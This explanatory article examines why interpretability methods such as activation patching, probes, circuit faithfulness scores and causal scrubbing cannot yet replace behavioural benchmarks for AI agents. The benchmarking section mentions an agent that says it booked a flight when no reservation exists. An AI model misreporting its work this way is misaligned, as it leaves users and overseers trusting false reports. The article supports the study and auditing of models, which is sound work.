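# The limits of AI interpretability and the continuing need for behavioural benchmarks

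## What do interpretability and behavioural benchmarks measure?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs, mainly by examining and changing the computation inside it. A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or situations on which researchers score only what a model does. Both are needed because developers of modern AI systems design a training process that sets the billions of numbers determining what a model computes, rather than choosing each number themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

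Developers increasingly deploy these models as agents, which act over many steps and usually have tools, memory and an environment to work in. Researchers disagree about how to establish that an agent is safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability methods "cannot yet replace comprehensive behavioural benchmarking". Judging that claim requires knowing what each kind of test measures.

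### Layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of similar layers. A model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the similar prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This pair of prompts appears in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use it to teach beginners in *PatchLens*.

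The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the word "in" can pick up something about the Eiffel Tower. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, MLPs often do the work of recalling facts. Both parts add their results to a running vector instead of overwriting it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, for each position:

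*vector after layer n = vector after layer n − 1 + attention output of layer n + MLP output of layer n*

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each part of the network only adds to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the contributions, and researchers can ask how much any single part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each pass through the network yields one token, so an agent that writes ten thousand tokens runs the whole network ten thousand times.

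### Features and superposition

The individual numbers inside an MLP are called neurons. A single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, often directions in activation space, that are each taken to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict whether its concept is present, and that changing the feature change the behaviour connected with that concept.

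Superposition is the leading explanation of why neurons carry several meanings. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a measurement along its direction gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two features are active at once, both with strength 1, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when features seldom occur together. Each neuron also takes part in at least two features, which makes inspecting neurons one at a time confusing.

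Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have far more room for this kind of packing. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders to try to undo it. These are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. But superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which neurons came to represent several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

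### Reading activations and changing them

Some methods only read activations. Suppose a researcher collects activations from several hundred sentences about landmarks, labels each one with the landmark's country, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the country, but the model may not use that information. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label. As a partial check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. The gap between the two accuracies indicates how much of the probe's success comes from the activations rather than its own flexibility.

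Another reading method, the logit lens, uses the model's final conversion step to turn an intermediate layer's activations into token predictions, as if the model ended at that layer. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the model then stops answering "Paris", the component was needed for that answer. If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, because another component may be able to do the same job.

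Activation patching is more specific and takes three runs:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", for comparison.
3. The researcher repeats the second run, but at one chosen place puts in the stored activation from the first.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the output. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation across, the model answered "Paris", even though "France" had ranked higher in the logit lens at that layer. Researchers usually measure the effect as the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.80 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.41 in the third, the patch would have closed half the gap.

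Activation patching can reveal different components depending on the pair of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues describe swapping activations between a prompt about the capital of Italy and one about the capital of France. The swap identifies the components that matter for the difference between the prompts but misses those responsible for what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends small changes to the prompt for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

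A proposed mechanism usually takes the form of a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections thought to produce one behaviour. The best-known example is a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model tends to predict C. In small transformers without MLPs, two attention heads (units that make up the attention part of a layer) produce this prediction together. The first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains a trace of B. At the second B, the other head finds the position with that trace and makes C more likely. Ablating such heads in these small models impairs their ability to use patterns in the prompt. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, where a proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and researchers need to test separately whether it matches how the model produces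 the behaviour.

### What a benchmark of an agent records

A benchmark for a simple chatbot can consist of questions and an answer key, but an agent also changes its environment, so a benchmark for agents has to record more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms for the parts of such a benchmark. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the agent's messages, tool calls and any written reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. An agent asked to book a flight may say that it has done so, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the transcript, the outcome or both.

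The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, are real problem reports from Python projects. The agent edits the code, and a program then runs the project's tests. The agent passes if the failing tests now succeed and no others have broken. The score does not depend on how the agent found the repair.

An agent's behaviour also varies between trials, so its score depends on how one counts successes. If each trial independently has a 75% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first figure matters to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, and the second to a customer who needs a booking to work every time.

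An AI agent consists of a model and an agent harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that an evaluation of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. Probing and patching, by contrast, are experiments on the model alone, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token.

Written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer, is hard to classify as either kind of evidence. Some authors class reading it as interpretability because it seems to explain a decision. Sharkey and colleagues allow that reading it could be called an interpretability technique, but add that it makes no direct use of the model's internals. Written reasoning counts here as behavioural evidence because the model outputs it and any complete transcript includes it.

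### The claim in its setting

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind write mainly about keeping networks of AI agents safe, rather than about interpretability. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first arise from a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. To keep such a network safe, they propose that agents trade services under rules in virtual markets partly insulated from the outside world. Their safeguards come in four layers: the design of the market; "baseline agent safety", the requirements each agent must meet to enter and stay in the market; monitoring; and outside regulation, including liability and insurance.

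The claim about benchmarks appears in the second layer, where interpretability is one of several requirements, along with resistance to attack and a reliable way to stop the agent. Tomašev and colleagues credit the field with real progress, including work on circuits and sparse autoencoders, and treat the monitoring of written reasoning as a parallel approach. They consider the faithfulness and scalability of current techniques open problems, and conclude that interpretability helps with auditing decisions but cannot yet replace behavioural benchmarks.

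The DeepMind paper offers no experiment to support this claim and says that a full review of these established research areas is beyond its scope. It relies instead on two surveys. One, by Sharkey and colleagues, is the nearest thing the field has to its own list of unsolved problems, and was written by researchers from AI companies, universities and independent laboratories. A summary table in the DeepMind paper also uses "interpretability" more loosely than most of the technical literature does, describing it as "auditable decision and action trails", which an ordinary log of tool calls could partly supply.

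The claim that interpretability cannot yet replace behavioural benchmarks still allows it to supplement them. A scheme of layered defences would use both anyway, since it relies on different safeguards failing in different ways. The claim also applies only to the methods available when it was made, and better methods could overturn it. They had not clearly done so by the middle of 2026. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to then, still list incompleteness and poor scaling among the open problems and describe mechanistic methods as a complement to behavioural evaluation.

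### Faithfulness, scale and replacement

The argument from faithfulness and scalability to "cannot yet replace" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true of the computation that produced the behaviour. For example, a model that answers "Paris" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in may have stored a city for each landmark, or it may work out the country and then give that country's capital. The appearance of "France" at layer 20 makes the second account plausible. Both accounts predict the same answer for any landmark in a capital city, such as the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, so outputs on these prompts alone cannot show which is right, but the accounts differ in what the middle layers should contain.

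In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanatory faithfulness from behavioural faithfulness. An explanation of a model must imply what the activations should be at each layer, and it has explanatory faithfulness over a range of inputs to the degree that these closely match the model's own activations. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. If the activations don't match, the explanation may be a "just-so story" that gives only the illusion of understanding.

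Few explanations are detailed enough to meet this definition, which requires them to imply an activation at every layer. The definition also sets no threshold for a close match, and it ties faithfulness to a range of inputs. If the prompts include the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the second account predicts "Rome", so the two accounts also predict different outputs. An explanation that holds on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another. Still, the definition specifies what a faithful explanation would have to get right, which plausibility does not. Sharkey and colleagues write that faithful and plausible explanations are often hard to tell apart, and that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

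Interpretability methods also differ in how easily they scale. Researchers have a detailed, experimentally supported account of how small transformers continue a repeated sequence, but it covers only one behaviour in very small models. Probes need little enough compute to run on very large models, but they show only that some piece of information is present.

Replacing behavioural benchmarks with interpretability would require more than faithful explanations at scale. Whether the flight reservation exists depends on the booking tool, the harness and the database as well as the model, so even a complete account of the model would leave part of the outcome unexplained. Interpretability also depends on behavioural tests. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other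 practical goal. An explanation that met this standard could serve some of the purposes of a benchmark, but researchers would have to run the model and compare its behaviour with the explanation's predictions to find out whether it did.

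## How is the faithfulness of a circuit tested, and when does the test mislead?

Researchers test whether a proposed circuit produces a behaviour by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains. They call the resulting score the circuit's faithfulness, but it measures only behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the circuit and the full model give the same outputs.

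### The basic test

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, examined how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The test had four steps:

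1. They chose a behaviour and a metric. A model gives every token a raw score, or logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 for the whole model.
2. They proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.
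3. They ablated everything else in the attention layers, replacing each output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. The average preserves the information that a name comes next, but not which name.
4. They compared the circuit with the whole model. The circuit's logit difference averaged 3.10, or 87% of the model's.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task, so the 26 heads are enough only in combination with parts of the model that the circuit leaves out.

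Later studies usually also measure a floor, which is the model's score after researchers ablate every component under study. If m is the metric, M the whole model, C the circuit and ∅ the fully ablated model, the normalised score is:

*F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))*

A faithfulness score (F) of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the whole model. Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit. Then F = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Now suppose the researchers keep the same model and circuit but replace activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages. The logit difference falls to −0.5 for the fully ablated model and 1.3 for the circuit, so F = 1.8 / 4.5 = 0.4.

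F can exceed 1, so it is not the percentage of the mechanism that researchers have found. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that this happens because ablating the rest of the model also removes components that suppressed the answer. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 3.48, meaning it favoured the answer far more strongly than the whole model did.

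### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

A high F shows that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour alone under the chosen ablation. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers ablate it and leave the rest of the model running. If performance drops to the floor, the circuit is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses one scale for both tests. If the circuit is perfect, the model scores 1 with only the circuit running and 0 with only the circuit ablated.

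A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. *Sparse Transformer* examined 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, and 14 had an F of at least 0.95. But removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model could also predict the word without the circuit.

Completeness is a stricter requirement than faithfulness, because the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. An explanation that named only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the mechanism. Removing that circuit from the model would not reduce performance, so it would also look unnecessary. To expose such cases, they remove the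 same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and check that the two still perform alike. In the example, removing the named circuit leaves no components in the explanation, while the model still produces the answer with the other copy.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, was less complete but more faithful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

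A full test of completeness would try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. The circuit failed a harder test, in which a search for the worst subsets found a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests above show which components matter, but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both. The researcher must state a hypothesis about what each part of the model computes, and the method then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

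Suppose a small model receives three numbers and has to judge whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits these swaps:

- The activation of A can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs.
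- The activation of B cannot come from (8, 0, 4), because 0 is not greater than 3, but it can come from any input whose second number is.
- The activation of C can come from any input at all.

The method selects permitted swaps at random and makes all the selected swaps at once, working back from the output. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should not change. Redwood Research preferred real activations to zeros and averages because real activations fall within the range of values that later layers normally receive, but carry no information about the current input.

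The team first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Their most detailed hypothesis preserved 72% of the model's performance, while two less detailed versions preserved 88% and 84%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. They then used ordinary web text to test the standard account of how a two-layer transformer continues a repeated sequence, which preserved only 35%. The account captured the general idea but described this model poorly. After they revised it to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and to let information flow along several more paths, it preserved 86%.

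Causal scrubbing can also pass false hypotheses. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis may also score too well if it ignores components that work against the answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many tiny models, including some trained on modular arithmetic.

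### How the choice of ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or the connections between them, what they used as replacements, and which token positions they changed. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0% and above 100%.

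The faithfulness score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the model and 3.2 for the circuit on one prompt, and 1.0 and 1.5 on another. Averaging first gives 2.35 / 2.5, or 94%. Dividing first gives 80% and 150%, which average to 115%.

The choice of replacement affects the result partly because it changes the task. Wang and colleagues' averages give the circuit the information that a name comes next, which it would have to compute itself if the replacements were zeros. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this effect on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three automatic search methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuits, but all three recovered them perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the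 search used.

Work on newer models has confirmed that faithfulness scores depend on the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function, by default replacing activations with those from altered prompts. When it used average activations instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in the older IOI circuit, which had an F of 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from other prompts. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the study says which ablation produced it.

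### What the average hides

A circuit can match a model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit did not match the model on many individual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues found a more systematic failure. GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, too few to have much effect on an average over all prompts. They therefore counted how often a circuit chose the same name as the model separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. With averages as replacements, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Three circuits found by automated methods had the same weakness,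 and the best reproduced 41.7% of the errors.

The gap also appeared on a set of science questions where Google's Gemma-2 model gave wrong answers to 38% of the examples used to search for a circuit, so it is not limited to tasks where errors may be too rare to influence the search. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can change. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank and one reversed, but all the gaps on the IOI task remained.

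To find what the IOI circuit was missing, they restored the outputs of selected heads at 63 combinations of head and position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reached 20.4%, so the restored heads were supplying specific information. Some of it was about the object in the sentence. Replacing this with information from a prompt that named a different object, such as "snack" instead of "bone", restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced.

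The original circuit explains how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task but leaves out most of the computation behind the model's mistakes. Someone using the circuit to diagnose a failure could not tell this from its high F.

Not every circuit has this problem. On the Python documentation task, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, though its F was only 0.651. A circuit that researchers had found by hand had a nearly perfect F of 1.017 but reproduced only 35.8% of the errors. Across all prompts, the automatically found circuit agreed with the model about 67% of the time, and the hand-found circuit about 62%.

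### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Those two circuits differ in size, so the comparison is not quite fair. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's probabilities for all possible tokens matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, except on one task, where they counted valid answers. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second set of prompts.

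The study covered four tasks in ordinary trained models and ten in small models built to contain a known circuit. Geng and colleagues first made candidate circuits by randomly exchanging parts of the known circuits for other parts of the model, so that any misranking could not be due to a search method. When they used activations from other prompts as replacements, faithfulness misranked pairs on all fourteen tasks, at rates between 0.7% and 16.3%. They then tested circuits found by four automated search methods. On the four tasks in ordinary models, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Using the logit difference instead of the full set of probabilities barely changed the results.

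Most of these mistakes were small. The circuit rated more faithful did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search method. The researchers ran each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings are probably due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the results when the replacement activations were zeros. On a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of the pairs made by random exchange, and in those pairs the circuit rated more faithful did worse by an average of 25.5 points.

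Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the altered signals, rather than because it does what the model does. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts. Restoring the model's own signals on some connections outside the circuits corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

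The experiment shows that which of two circuits is judged better can depend on context, but it does not provide a better way to score them. The researchers tried up to 50 combinations of connections for each pair, and the restored signals may have given a circuit information it could not have computed alone. Their measure of which circuit is better also depends on ablation and compares only answers, not mechanisms.

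### Interventions that create their own effect

Ablation and patching assume that the altered model still works in its usual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside the range the model produces on ordinary inputs. This may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, or it may trigger computations that the model doesn't normally perform.

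The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can produce an illusion. Imagine an activation that consists of two numbers:

- Later layers ignore the first number, which is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B.
- Later layers would respond to the second number, but it is 0 on both prompts.

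The activation is therefore (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and the difference between them has no effect on the output. Suppose a researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The measurement along this direction is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. To raise B's measurement to A's, the patch adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1), which changes the activation on B to (0, 1). The second number was 0 on both prompts but is now 1, and the later layers respond to it. The researcher sees the output change and concludes that the model stores the relevant feature along the diagonal. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

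Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Patching it reduced the logit difference on the IOI task by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two figures and reports a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that such effects can still be meaningful.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately created this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used optimisation to search for a direction that controls whether the model writes "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their effect from the hidden pathway, because the search had found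 whatever changed the output most easily. On a subject–verb agreement task, the figure was at most 7% for GPT-2 small, which has a strong mechanism of its own for that task, but it was much higher for the larger models.

Checking whether the patched activation looked normal did not help. On the pronoun task, the false successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, by two common measures. Liu and Chen had better results when they held each neuron in later layers within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and checked whether the intervention's effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

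Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons, and none of the patches of whole activations did. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen had barred from using the most obvious directions, where about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range. For now, the evidence gives more reason to distrust directions found by optimisation than patches of whole activations.

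### Controls and held-out tests

Each of these faults has at least a partial remedy.

| Fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model has other routes to the same answer | Ablate the circuit itself, and search for subsets whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently | There are too many subsets to try them all |
| Many circuits of this size might do as well | Compare with random circuits of equal size | Random circuits are weak competitors |
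| The score depends on the ablation | Repeat the test with several kinds of replacement | All of them change the circuit's surroundings |
| The average hides failures | Report the spread across prompts, and agreement on the model's errors | The circuit may reach the same answer in another way |
| The circuit fits only the prompts used to find it | Test on new prompts and on new kinds of prompt | Untested kinds of prompt |
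| A patched direction activates a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation at the same place, and check for out-of-range neurons later on | Unusual combinations of normal values |

Comparing a circuit with random ones takes little compute, and serious candidates usually pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. In *Circuit Condensation*, median accuracy was 0.52 after removing the IOI circuits and 0.98 after removing the same number of random connections. These results show that the circuits are not arbitrary, but the test is easy to pass because most random sets of connections have almost nothing to do with the task. The random additions that Zhang and colleagues used were a harder test because they had the same structure as the real ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis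 in LLMs* turns such comparisons into formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts.

Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompt is more demanding, and can reveal failures that new prompts from the same template would not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took a circuit found on IOI sentences with two people and scored it on other versions of the task. The circuit's faithfulness was already poor on the original sentences, at 0.07, and fell to −0.62 on sentences with three people.

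Comparing the direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation would have exposed the illusory direction in GPT-2 small, but this check can also raise false alarms. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that another direction, which Makelov and colleagues had confirmed with further experiments, also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a direction is illusory.

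None of these checks removes context distortion, and Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without it. One way to avoid the problem is to use the circuit to predict something new about the intact model, as Wang and colleagues did on a small scale. Their circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, so the model should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. To test this, they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part that the model had to complete. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. It was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the other name instead. The test involved no ablation, so the result cannot be an artefact of ablation. But as Wang and colleagues admit, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit,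 and any other mechanism that relies on repeated names would have produced the same errors.

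## Can different explanations pass the same test?

The errors that Wang and colleagues predicted support several different explanations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is non-identifiable when other, incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind does not help to choose between them, because they all predict it.

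### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal components, A and B. It then outputs "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component could produce it alone.

The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To test one, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0. Testing {A} sets B to 0, so the output equals A, which equals X. The same holds for {B} with A set to 0, and {A, B} is the whole model, so its output is unchanged. These three circuits all have perfect faithfulness scores, and only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

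Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that contains everything the model uses, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B would not change the model, so any rule that treats the two components alike must rank {A} and {B} equally.

Interventions on single components separate the candidates. If the researcher forces A to 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} does not contain A, so it still outputs X, which does not match the model's output when X is 0.

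| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | X |
| {B} | X | X | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} matches the model in every column. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can rule out surviving explanations but never add new ones. In this example, the researcher knows where to intervene, but in a large network a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations (here, "either pathway suffices") instead of picking one until someone finds those interventions.

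### Dead salmons and null comparisons

The title refers to a neuroscience experiment from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will pass a significance test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

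The equivalent check in interpretability is to run a method on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and see whether the method still returns an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment that trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

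The test behind this comparison is simple. If B is the number of random networks and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is:

*p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)*

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

A probe that fails this test may still have found real information. In another experiment, the researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using only the vectors that Pythia-160m, a small open model, assigns to tokens before its first layer, the probes explained about 45% of the variation. They still explained 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers gave better results than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Only that improvement is evidence of something the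 layers compute.

The wider proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report how much error remains, how much the result varies between datasets and random seeds, how it compares with suitable null models, and whether other explanations fit equally well. Researchers could still choose questions, kinds of explanation or error measures that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers could see those choices.

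One objection is that the failures are specific to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. This reply is persuasive for false discoveries, but null comparisons help much less with non-identifiability, because {A} and {B} would both easily beat a randomised model and still be tied.

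### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can count the explanations that pass a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR with perfect accuracy.

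They then tried to work out what each circuit computes by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. This step is ambiguous too. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If activations above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only those above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

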